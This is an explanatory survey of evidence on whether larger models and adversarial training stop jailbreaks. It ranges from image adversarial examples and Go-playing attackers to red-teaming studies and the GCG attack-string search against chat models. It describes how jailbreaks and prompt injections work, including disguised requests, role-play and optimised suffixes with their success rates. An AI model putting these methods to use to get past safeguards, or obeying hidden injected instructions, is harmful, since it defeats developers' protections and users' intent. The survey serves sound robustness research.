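# Scale and adversarial training as remedies for jailbreaks: what was expected and what was measured

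## What a jailbreak is and how resistance to one is measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer tried to block. Language models are programs that learn from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text they receive. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. Developers do not want them to help with things like building weapons or breaking into computers, so they train the models to decline such requests and add other safeguards, including filters, monitoring and account bans. Users have found ways past these safeguards since ChatGPT first appeared. For years, many researchers expected that larger, more capable models and more training on the attacks themselves would put an end to jailbreaks. Whether they were right depends partly on what counts as an end to jailbreaks and partly on how one measures a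 model's resistance to them.

For example, suppose a library trains its chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot politely declines to say. The reader then seeks the same fact with different wording, by asking for a newspaper report of the trial that would follow the last chapter. The chatbot writes the report and names the accused in the first line.

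In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks, which defeat the designer's intent, from prompt injection, which defeats the user's. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to summarise a page of book reviews in which the page's owner has hidden a line telling any AI system to recommend a particular bookshop. If the chatbot follows the hidden instruction, it acts against the user's wishes. Usage varies, and Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call this case "indirect prompt injection". They use "prompt injection" for a wider family of attacks, including some that users type in themselves.

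Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though the threshold for "most" varies between studies. Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two lesser grades: a minor jailbreak, which gets through only requests that the safeguards block as a precaution, and a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks some specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's draft severity scale from summer 2026 scores a jailbreak on four things: its breadth, how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how little work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could obtain it.

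### Why a disguised request gets through

A chat model is first pretrained to predict text from a very large and varied collection. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, typically by rewarding the answers that human raters or another AI system prefer. Both stages adjust the same internal numbers, called weights. Refusal training makes the model likely to refuse requests like those in the refusal data, but it does not add a separate rule that checks the meaning of each request.

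Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two ways for refusal training to fail. The first is competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these objectives against each other, for instance by adding innocent-looking demands about the form of the answer that leave little room for a refusal. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than refusal training does, so a model may understand and answer a harmful request in a rare language or an odd encoding because it was never trained on examples of refusing in one.

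Wei and colleagues tested these hypotheses by building new attacks based on each principle, then removing the feature that was supposed to make them work. When they reversed the instructions in one attack that relied on competing objectives, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave no forbidden answer to any request in the test set. This is decent evidence that the conflict between objectives made the attack succeed, at least in that case. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses both failure modes and applies the second to combinations of disguises, on the hypothesis that a model may resist each disguise alone but fail when several are combined.

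### Adversarial training

If the trouble is that refusal training never included the disguise, the natural remedy is to include it. Adversarial training does this in a loop:

1. Attack the current model and collect the inputs that make it fail.
2. Add them to the training data, each paired with the correct response. For a jailbreak, that is a refusal.
3. Retrain on a mixture of these and ordinary examples.
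4. Go back to the start with the new model.

The search for attacks is repeated after each round of training because attacks that worked on the old model may well fail on the new one, so a new search is needed to find the remaining weaknesses. Training also includes ordinary examples because a model could otherwise resist every jailbreak by refusing everything. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) follows this procedure closely, with a growing pool of attacked examples and a training set drawn each round from both the pool and clean data.

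The mathematical statement of the goal comes from image classification, where tiny alterations to a picture can make a network misread it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in S}\ L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. In it, *x* is an input, such as a photograph stored as a list of numbers, and *y* is the right answer for it, perhaps "cat". The symbol δ is a change to the input, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make. The weights are θ, and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The "max" is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change that makes the loss largest. The 𝔼 is the average over pairs of inputs and answers drawn from *D*, the distribution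 of cases the model is supposed to handle. The "min" is the defender's problem of choosing the weights that make this average worst-case loss as small as possible. The training loop roughly solves both problems. The attack step approximates the maximum, and the retraining step brings the weights a little closer to the minimum.

The formula is attractive because a small loss for every change in *S* guarantees that no change in *S* fools the model. But a practical search finds a damaging change without proving that it is the most damaging one, so a low loss in training may only mean that the search was weak. The guarantee also does not cover changes outside *S*.

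For photographs, a defensible choice of *S* is the set of changes that shift each pixel too little for a person to notice, because a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after such a change. A jailbreak in plain language, however, may replace every word as long as the underlying request stays the same (so the "+" in the formula isn't literal addition), and nobody has a formula for "the same request". Whoever trains the model has to pick a stand-in for the full set of possible rewordings, such as nonsense strings added to the prompt, paraphrases, or translations, and the model learns to withstand the attacks in that stand-in.

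Adversarial training may not protect a model against attacks that differ from those it was trained on. Howe and colleagues trained text classifiers against attack strings placed at the end of the input, then moved the strings. The larger models kept most of their resistance when the string was nine-tenths of the way through the input, but no model of any size reliably kept it when the string was at the very front. The researchers ran the front-of-prompt test with only one random seed, so its details deserve some caution, though moving the string is a very mild departure from the training attacks.

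### What the attacker sees, and whether the attacker adapts

The set *S* defines what an attacker may change. A full threat model also specifies what the attacker can see and what resources the attacker can use.

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each small change to the input would change the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access further, since some services reveal the probabilities behind each answer and others return only the text. Vassilev and colleagues add a gray-box range in between, for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. An attacker can also use full access to an open model to develop an input and then try it on a closed model, which researchers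 call a transfer attack.

An attack can be fixed or adaptive whatever access the attacker has to the model. A fixed test runs a stored list of known jailbreaks against the model. An adaptive attacker designs or adjusts the attack to beat a particular defence, and can do this through an ordinary chat window by rewording each attempt in response to the last refusal. Fixed tests are easy to run and repeat, but they overstate the strength of the defence. The jailbreaks on the list were chosen because they beat earlier models, and a developer may have trained on those prompts or similar ones. A model can therefore score perfectly on the list without being any harder to break for someone who tries something new. Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows how the defence works, and Nasr and colleagues complain that most work on language models no longer makes this assumption.

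### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report robustness, meaning how well a model keeps behaving correctly when someone is trying to make it fail, as an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rate is normally the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded, not the share of attempts, so the name is slightly misleading. If a tester counts a request as broken when any one of a hundred attempts works, the rate depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed.

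If each of *K* attempts has an independent chance *p* of success, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At *p* = 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
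| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Each row repeats the row above it, shifted one column to the right. A defence that cuts the chance of success per attempt by a factor of ten only makes the attacker try ten times as many times. This is a small gain if attempts take almost no money or effort, but it may be a large one if each attempt risks an account ban.

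The formula's prediction depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. If a model always complies with one request in a hundred and never with the others, the attack success rate is also 1% on a single attempt, but it is still 1% after a thousand. Real models fall somewhere in between, and an adaptive attacker, who learns from failures, may do better than the formula predicts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. None succeeded on one attempt each. When they sampled a hundred answers to each request, 50% of the requests succeeded according to the judge they used for quality, and about 42% according to an informal reading by hand. The model is old and the list is short, but in this test a single refusal was plainly poor evidence of how the model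 would respond to repeated attempts.

The measured success rate depends as much on the judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded, as on the attack budget. Some studies count an attack as successful if the answer lacks a stock phrase of refusal; others have a second model grade whether the answer is specific and convincing. Nguyen and colleagues used both methods to score attacks that translate the request into less common languages, and got success rates of 96% with the first and 2.7% with the second. On one of the three models they tested, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. How often a judge is too lenient or too severe also varies between models. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the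 judge errs towards leniency on one system and severity on the other. The problem is worse for a well-defended model. If the true rate is 1% and the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, most of the recorded successes are the judge's errors.

Two success rates are comparable only if the requests, the budget and the judge match, and in published work they often do not. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which a new method scored 89% with 392 answers per request to choose from, while an established one scored 31% with a single answer. Most attacks also have adjustable settings, so even with matched budgets, testing only one setting can miss requests on which another would succeed. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the share for the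 best single setting.

### Three versions of the promise

People who expected larger models and adversarial training to deal with jailbreaks expected different things, and the evidence bears differently on each.

The boldest claim for scale and adversarial training is that they will eliminate jailbreaks. A single reliable jailbreak refutes this for a given model, no matter how many resources the attack took, so the right test is a strong adaptive attacker with a large budget. Few developers now defend the claim. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible", and elsewhere that every safeguard the industry uses is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks.

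A more modest expectation is that jailbreaks survive but take too much effort or money for most attackers. Anthropic makes a similar claim about its own safeguards, which it says make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort". A success rate alone is little evidence for such a claim. Testing it requires measuring how many attempts, hours or dollars a jailbreak takes, and estimating who would spend that much. Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their attackers ample computation because they want to know whether a defence can fail, not how hard it is to defeat. Their kind of test shows much more directly whether jailbreaks have disappeared than how much effort they take.

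The remaining version of the promise is that as models grow, defence will need less computation relative to attack. Howe and colleagues measure this by fixing an attack success rate, say 2%, and plotting the computation an attacker needs to reach it against the computation the defender has used for adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. If the slope for a given model is 1, the attacker must double computation whenever the defender does. If it is one half, the attacker needs only about 41% more each time the defender doubles, so the defender's computation must grow faster than the attacker's. A larger model might have an equally unfavourable slope and still take more computation to attack for the same amount used on defence. The promise concerns this shift from one model size to the next.

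## Up to 2022: why scale and adversarial training were expected to work

The idea that a larger model might be easier to defend comes from image classification, where researchers were testing it years before ChatGPT appeared. An image classifier is a network that assigns a picture a label such as "horse" or "truck". It should be much easier to defend than a chatbot, since each picture has one right label and the attacker may only change the pixels slightly.

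### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make every network they studied mislabel every picture they tried by changing the picture in a barely visible way. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. To make one, they picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce it. In one demonstration, the network labelled altered pictures of quite different things as "ostrich".

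Random noise has a much weaker effect. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got about half of them right. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large made the network wrong every time. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on a separate set of pictures, so the weakness wasn't specific to one training run.

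The same researchers were already feeding adversarial examples back into training. They mixed a constantly refreshed pool of them with the ordinary digits, and the error rate of a small network fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of that size with a standard training method. They were trying to make the network more accurate and measured these errors on ordinary digits, so the experiment left open whether the network had become harder to fool.

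Searching for the smallest change was also too slow to repeat throughout the training of a large network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a faster method, which works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, then moves every pixel a small fixed amount in that direction. Training on pictures made this way cut a network's error rate under the same attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported that this training did little against attacks that take many small steps instead of one, and that larger networks seemed to resist attacks better, especially when adversarially trained.

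### Why size should matter

Mądry and colleagues, whose formula for adversarial training appeared in the previous section, greatly strengthened the case for size. They trained against a many-step attack, which repeatedly nudges the pixels to raise the loss and pulls them back whenever they leave the permitted range. To check whether this search was missing much worse changes, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at many different altered pictures, but the losses were all similar. They concluded that a network that withstood this attack would probably withstand any other attack that relies on the same kind of information, though they allowed that rare, much worse changes might exist.

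The argument for larger networks is geometrical. Suppose each picture is a dot on a sheet of paper, and the classifier draws a line with the cats on one side and the dogs on the other. A straight line may be enough to separate the dots. But an attacker can move each dot anywhere inside a small box around it, so a robust classifier has to keep the whole box on the correct side. A line that avoids all the boxes may have to bend a lot, and a small network can't draw such a complicated line.

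Their experiments fitted the argument. They doubled the size of a digit-reading network several times and made a network for photographs ten times wider. When trained against the many-step attack, the smallest networks gave every picture the same label, although they could learn the ordinary task well. The loss under attack fell as the networks grew. The best digit network labelled 89% of digits correctly under the strongest attack. The best photograph network labelled only 45.8% of pictures correctly under attack, against 87.3% without one. Its test pictures came from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and the attacker could shift each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Later researchers kept this test, so readers can compare scores from year to year, allowing for some differences in the attacks.

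Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, then tried much deeper networks on ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 categories. Going from 152 layers to 338 raised the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack by 2.4 percentage points, but raised the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks on ordinary pictures by only 0.5 points. Accuracy under attack was still rising at 638 layers, well past the depth at which ordinary accuracy stopped improving. This was perhaps the best early evidence for scale, because it suggested that networks considered huge at the time were still too small to classify pictures well under attack.

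However, the test was lenient in that the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, chosen at random, which is harder than producing any wrong label at all. The training also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, from 78.9% for a network trained in the usual way to 62.3% for one trained only on attacked pictures.

Xie and Yuille also showed that a weak test can make a defence look much stronger than it is. They retrained a network using a published defence with its original settings. The network's accuracy was 38.1% against a ten-step attack and 2.1% against a 2,000-step attack.

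### Why more data should matter

A network can also do well under attack on the pictures it trained on but fail under attack on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that a network trained on CIFAR-10 resisted almost every attack on its training pictures but labelled only 47% of new pictures correctly under attack. They suspected that the training set was too small, and they proved that such a shortage can occur in a simplified setting.

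In that setting each example is a list of *d* numbers. The examples of one class scatter around a centre θ\*, those of the other class scatter around −θ\*, and each number carries random noise of size σ. The classes are far enough apart that a single training example is enough to classify new ones with at most 1% error. Now let an attacker shift every number by up to ε. Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number of training examples *n* must then grow roughly as

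$$n \sim \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

With appreciably fewer training examples, no learning method can produce a classifier that is right much more than half the time under attack, whatever the size of the network.

A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. The natural classifier averages the training examples to estimate the centre and checks which side of it a new example falls on. The true signal adds up to about *d* over all *d* numbers. The estimated centre also contains noise of about σ/√*n* in each number, which the defender can shrink only by averaging over more examples. The attacker can push every number in the direction that this noise makes most damaging, and these small pushes add up to about ε*d*σ/√*n*. The signal outweighs them only if *n* exceeds ε²σ², which is about ε²√*d* because σ in this setting is about *d*^(1/4).

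A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55. Real photographs don't form two neat clouds of points, so this figure doesn't predict how much data they need. Schmidt and colleagues also found a second artificial setting, closer to black-and-white digits, where a slightly more complex classifier removes the need for extra data, so the amount of extra data required for robustness evidently depends on the kind of data.

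Still, the suspicion about CIFAR-10 was a good one. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) collected 500,000 similar pictures without labels, had an ordinary classifier guess the labels, and ran adversarial training on all the pictures together. Accuracy under attack rose to 62.5%, compared with 55% to 57% for the best earlier methods in their comparison. Guessed labels are good enough because robustness mostly requires the network to keep the same answer when a picture is changed slightly, and it can be trained to do this even if the label is uncertain. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently found that unlabelled pictures gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled ones would have given.

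Carmon and colleagues also trained a network on the same 500,000 extra pictures without adversarial training. It classified 96.4% of ordinary pictures correctly, but none under attack. The extra data helped only in combination with training on attacks, which matters a lot for the later argument about language models. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) studied simple theoretical cases in which more data makes even a robust model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

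By about 2020, the optimists had a fairly coherent argument. They saw robustness as a harder version of an ordinary learning problem, one that needed larger networks and more data, and both were getting cheaper.

### What more computation bought

The record on CIFAR-10 rose from about 44% in 2017 to 71% in 2023. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how much further computation could take it. They adversarially trained 320 networks, varying the size, the strength of the training attack, the length of training and the use of artificially generated pictures. They then took the best network at each level of training computation and fitted a curve:

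$$\text{accuracy under attack} = C \times (\text{computation})^{0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by about 1.023, which would take a network from 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would require roughly five million times the computation, though this figure is unreliable because the exponent is rounded and the networks covered only a hundredfold range of computation. The curve describes only the small gain from adding computation while keeping roughly the same training recipes. Other researchers had already passed 70% with better methods and more generated data.

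Debenedetti and colleagues also had trouble reproducing earlier results. They rebuilt one leading method from its description and code and got 59.9%, compared with the 63.6% the original researchers had reported. They took this as a sign that some of the gains depended on fine details of the training setup.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, did a more careful version of the same exercise and were kinder to scale. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated pictures and fitted the loss with a formula that researchers also use for language models. For generated pictures of perfect quality it reads

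$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

*N* is the number of weights in the network, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the amount of data grows. *E* is the loss that remains when both are unlimited.

The formula implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. Using the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of that size on more images and beat the record by about one point. With more computation they reached 73.71%, a new record at the time. So scale did help, provided that the computation was divided sensibly between network size and data.

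But the formula predicted that even with unlimited computation and perfect data, accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, which is about where people perform. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the day. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the record network, and the task is only to sort thumbnail photographs into ten classes. Without an attacker, the best networks classify the same photographs correctly almost 100% of the time. The gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack persists in newer systems. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that in models that handle both pictures and text, better results on clean inputs do not necessarily bring better results on attacked ones.

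Accuracy may stop at 90% because some attacked pictures no longer show what their labels say. Three members of the team, along with GPT-4, looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures (out of 10,000) that the best network had got wrong, and judged that 727 no longer matched their labels. Some had become a blur, and others now clearly showed something else, so that most of the human judges made the same mistake as the network. Without these pictures, the network's score rose to 79.5%, and the researchers' estimate for people rose from about 90% to 96%. Three judges from the same team are a very small panel, but their original result of about 90% agrees well with the ceiling in the formula.

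The permitted set of changes was therefore slightly wrong even for photographs. The limit of 8 brightness levels per pixel was supposed to ensure that an altered picture still showed the same thing, such as a horse, but about 7% of the test pictures no longer did. This fault in the test explains part of the apparent failure of adversarial training, but not most of it, because the network still trailed people by about 17 points on the valid pictures.

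### Superhuman Go programs

Image classifiers may have been easy to fool only because they were not very good yet. If so, a system far better than people at its task should be hard to fool. The board game Go is a good test of this. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory and each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, so from the beginning it trained against an opponent looking for its mistakes.

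*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an attacker solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet it loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo then fails to defend until it is too late. Human experts learned this method and beat several superhuman programs with it. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo was given more time and examined ten million positions per move.

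Wang and colleagues found another weakness before the ring. Their first attacker tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too soon and so ending the game while behind. After they added a rule that prevented this and ran the same attack again, the new attacker found the ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences meant to remove the weakness through training. They considered Go unusually favourable to the defender because the program is superhuman, the attacker can only make legal moves, and people can explain the ring trick to a beginner in a few minutes.

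KataGo's developer had supplied one of these defences. From December 2022, a small share of the program's practice games, at most a few tenths of a percent, started from positions that involved the ring. The updated program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the updated program, using 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence, and the attacker's win rate went from 0% back up to 92% with only a slight variation on the old trick. Another attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones. The developer added examples of the new attacks to the training too, but a further attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when the program searched very deeply.

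Tseng and colleagues next ran the full loop of adversarial training for nine rounds, with a new attacker in every round and 18% of the practice games played against the latest one. The final program beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, but the last attacker, which had used about a quarter of the defender's computation, won 42% of games against it at the deepest search they tested. They also trained a fresh attacker that had never played the intermediate versions, and it won 81% of games at a moderate search depth with less than 5% of the defender's computation. The final program took more computation to beat than the original at deeper search settings, but less at shallow ones.

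The last attempt was to replace the program's network with a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. Ring attacks still beat the program, so the original design was not the cause of the weakness.

The successful attacks on the program produced by the nine-round loop were all versions of the ring trick. They differed in the size and position of the ring and in what lay inside it, and a person who understood one would have little trouble with the rest. The program learned to handle each version it met without learning the general idea. This is a serious problem for adversarial training, because its value depends on what a model learns about attacks it has not seen. Language models may not fail in the same way, since they learn from far more varied material than a program that only plays itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspected that the narrowness of self-play was the cause.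 But the Go results make it hard to believe that great ability at a task brings robustness by itself.

### Two studies of language models in 2022

Evidence about language models was still thin at this point. The largest study came from Anthropic. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 people, mostly from an online job marketplace, to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. The workers made 38,961 attempts, usually of one to four messages each. They didn't know which model they had in front of them. There were three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights, and four types:

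- a plain language model with one example conversation to show it the format;
- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- a model that wrote 16 answers each time, from which a separate scoring model picked out the least harmful;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning to write answers that the scoring model rates highly.

At every turn of an attack, the workers saw two answers and marked the more harmful one. Anthropic trained the scoring model on these choices, using attacks on the largest model with 14 examples in its prompt. The reinforcement learning was therefore something like one round of adversarial training.

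Ganguli and colleagues had the workers rate their own success from 0 to 4 and used the scoring model to grade the worst answer in each conversation. By the scoring model's grades, the models with reinforcement learning became clearly harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend with size. This fits the pattern from image classifiers quite well, since size helped only when combined with training on attacks.

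The workers' own ratings, however, showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. This weakens the result considerably, because reinforcement learning had trained the models to get high scores from the same scoring model that was then used to evaluate them. A larger model may just have been better at getting those scores. The human ratings were not a firm standard either, since reviewers who reread a sample of 1,000 conversations had only poor to fair agreement on which attacks had succeeded.

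The models that chose from 16 answers were the hardest to attack overall, although at the largest size the reinforcement-learning model got equally good grades from the scoring model. Ganguli and colleagues suspected that the 16-answer models did well because they tended to be evasive. The attackers were also not especially determined. They earned a fixed sum per set of conversations, and some of them reused one template repeatedly. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff got harmful answers from the reinforcement-learning model by asking it to play a malevolent character, an attack type absent from the published collection.

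Redwood Research, a small AI safety organisation, chose a much narrower task and pursued it much further. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model continue fan fiction and trained a classifier to block every continuation in which somebody gets injured. They wanted a classifier so reliable that nobody could find a failure. Contractors wrote passages containing injuries that the classifier missed, and the team trained the classifier on these and repeated the process. Later, the contractors also had a tool that showed which words influenced the classifier most and suggested replacements.

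After this training, contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes on average to find a new failure, up from 13. Without the tool they needed 44 minutes, up from 20. The classifier did no worse on ordinary passages, so the doubling is a real gain if the goal is to slow attackers down, although half an hour of a contractor's time is not much of an obstacle. The project fell far short of eliminating failures.

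Redwood's team soon decided that the tone of their first public account of the work had been too positive. In a follow-up post in September 2022, they wrote that they had fallen well short of their aim. They still found failures when they sampled passages at random, and adversarial training had not made these failures any rarer. They did not conclude that the method can't work, since they might have made poor choices in how they trained the classifier. The project seems to be weak evidence against adversarial training in general, but decent evidence that a few rounds with human attackers are not enough even for a single, narrow kind of harm.

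### How firm the expectation was

The most confident statement on record, and one of the earliest, came in 2017, when Mądry and colleagues wrote that their findings "suggest that secure neural networks are within reach" and invited others to test this by attacking their networks. They called their CIFAR-10 result far from satisfactory, but believed that larger networks and further work in the same direction would lead to robust networks. In their conclusion they were more careful, writing only that the results "give us hope". Their claim was about small changes to the pixels of images, and seven years later it had not come true on CIFAR-10.

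Later statements are mostly hopes or open questions, and several come from people who were testing the idea and had doubts about it. Wang and colleagues treated it as an open question whether better average performance would also bring robustness, then presented their Go results as evidence that it does not. They still thought that much more adversarial training might make KataGo too hard to exploit in practice. For language models, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024) says "one might hope" that the usual course of ever larger pretraining, followed by some safety training before release, would make models substantially more robust. This remark introduces an experiment and does not predict its result.

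*Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), a talk by one of the researchers on both Go studies, gave the best reason for taking the hope seriously. Some AI problems had resisted researchers for more than a decade before being solved largely by adding computation and data. The failure of thousands of papers on adversarial examples to produce a solution therefore didn't, on its own, show that scale would fail too. Gleave called the answer "far from obvious" and expected it to depend on the type of attack. Enough adversarial training might well eliminate attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt, if developers could afford the computation. Attacks that talk a model into playing a role might become a bigger problem as models become more capable and pick up on more of the patterns that such attacks exploit.

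## 2023: optimised attacks and the arguments that scale would not be enough

When OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it warned that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". It was particularly interested in hearing about harmful answers that users had not tried to cause. By that evening, users had found several ways past the refusals, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*.

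When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported in its launch post, *GPT-4*, that more than 50 specialists had helped to attack the model before release, and that the model answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI also conceded that its work made bad behaviour harder to bring out "but doing so is still possible", and that it would need to monitor for abuse. Alex Albert, a student who ran a website of jailbreaks, was among those who tried to get past the restrictions. VentureBeat headlined its interview with him *Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch*. By April, Metz (2023) reported for Bloomberg, some users thought of getting round the restrictions as a kind of video game.

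OpenAI claimed only that training raises the effort a jailbreak takes. At this stage, people did nearly all of that work. Someone had to think of a trick, and then anyone else could copy it.

### Automatic search for attack text

Computer programs could fool image classifiers by searching for changes to an image that would make the classifier mislabel it. The same kind of search worked badly on chat models, which could have meant that safety training had made them robust to this kind of attack. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether the models were in fact robust or the search methods were too weak to find attacks that existed.

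The 2023 paper "Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" tested whether two existing search methods could make Vicuna, a small open chat model, produce toxic phrases. Each search could choose 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and neither succeeded more than 8% of the time. The searches were then tested on puzzles with known answers. Brute force had already found short texts that made GPT-2, an older and simpler model, produce some very unlikely continuation, and each search had to find any text with the same effect. The better method solved 11% of the puzzles, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Because these searches miss most of the answers known to exist, their failures can't show that a model has no weaknesses.

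Carlini and colleagues also attacked open models that accept images as well as text. These models convert images into the same kind of internal numbers as words, and pixels can be changed by tiny amounts, so existing attacks on image classifiers worked directly. The attack used the models' weights and succeeded every time on all four models tested. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search method would achieve the same with text alone.

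About a month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a string of tokens that often reads as near-gibberish. GCG scores each string by how likely the model is to begin its answer by agreeing, because a model that has begun to agree usually carries on. There are far too many strings to try them all, so GCG uses the model's weights to estimate which small changes to the string would help, tests a sample of those, keeps the best one and repeats. GCG is a workable approximation, for text, of the attacker's maximum in the formula for adversarial training.

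Zou and colleagues searched for a single string that worked on 25 requests, then tested it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2-7B-Chat, which had much more safety training. Vicuna was easy to attack, since an older search method also reached 98% on it, but that method reached only 35% on Llama 2.

They then looked for strings that worked on several open models at once and sent these to closed models. The table gives the share of 388 harmful requests that succeeded, counting a request as successful if any of a handful of strings worked.

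| Closed model | Request alone | With GCG strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 66.0% |

These figures are a bit rough. Zou and colleagues give 53.6% for GPT-4 elsewhere in the same paper, and PaLM 2 had eight chances to fail on each prompt. The scoring may also have counted too many attacks as successful. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows their procedure and describes it as counting an attack as successful if the answer contains none of about thirty stock phrases, such as an apology.

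The newer models did better, but Zou and colleagues doubted that this was good news for scale. Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, so a string that worked on Vicuna was likely to work on GPT-3.5 too, but Vicuna had no such connection to Claude. Claude's chat interface also seemed to have a separate filter in front of the model. With an extra step devised by hand, they still got a harmful answer out of Claude 2. A low transfer rate only means that strings made for other models rarely work on the target model, and is weak evidence of what a search with access to Claude 2's own weights would have found.

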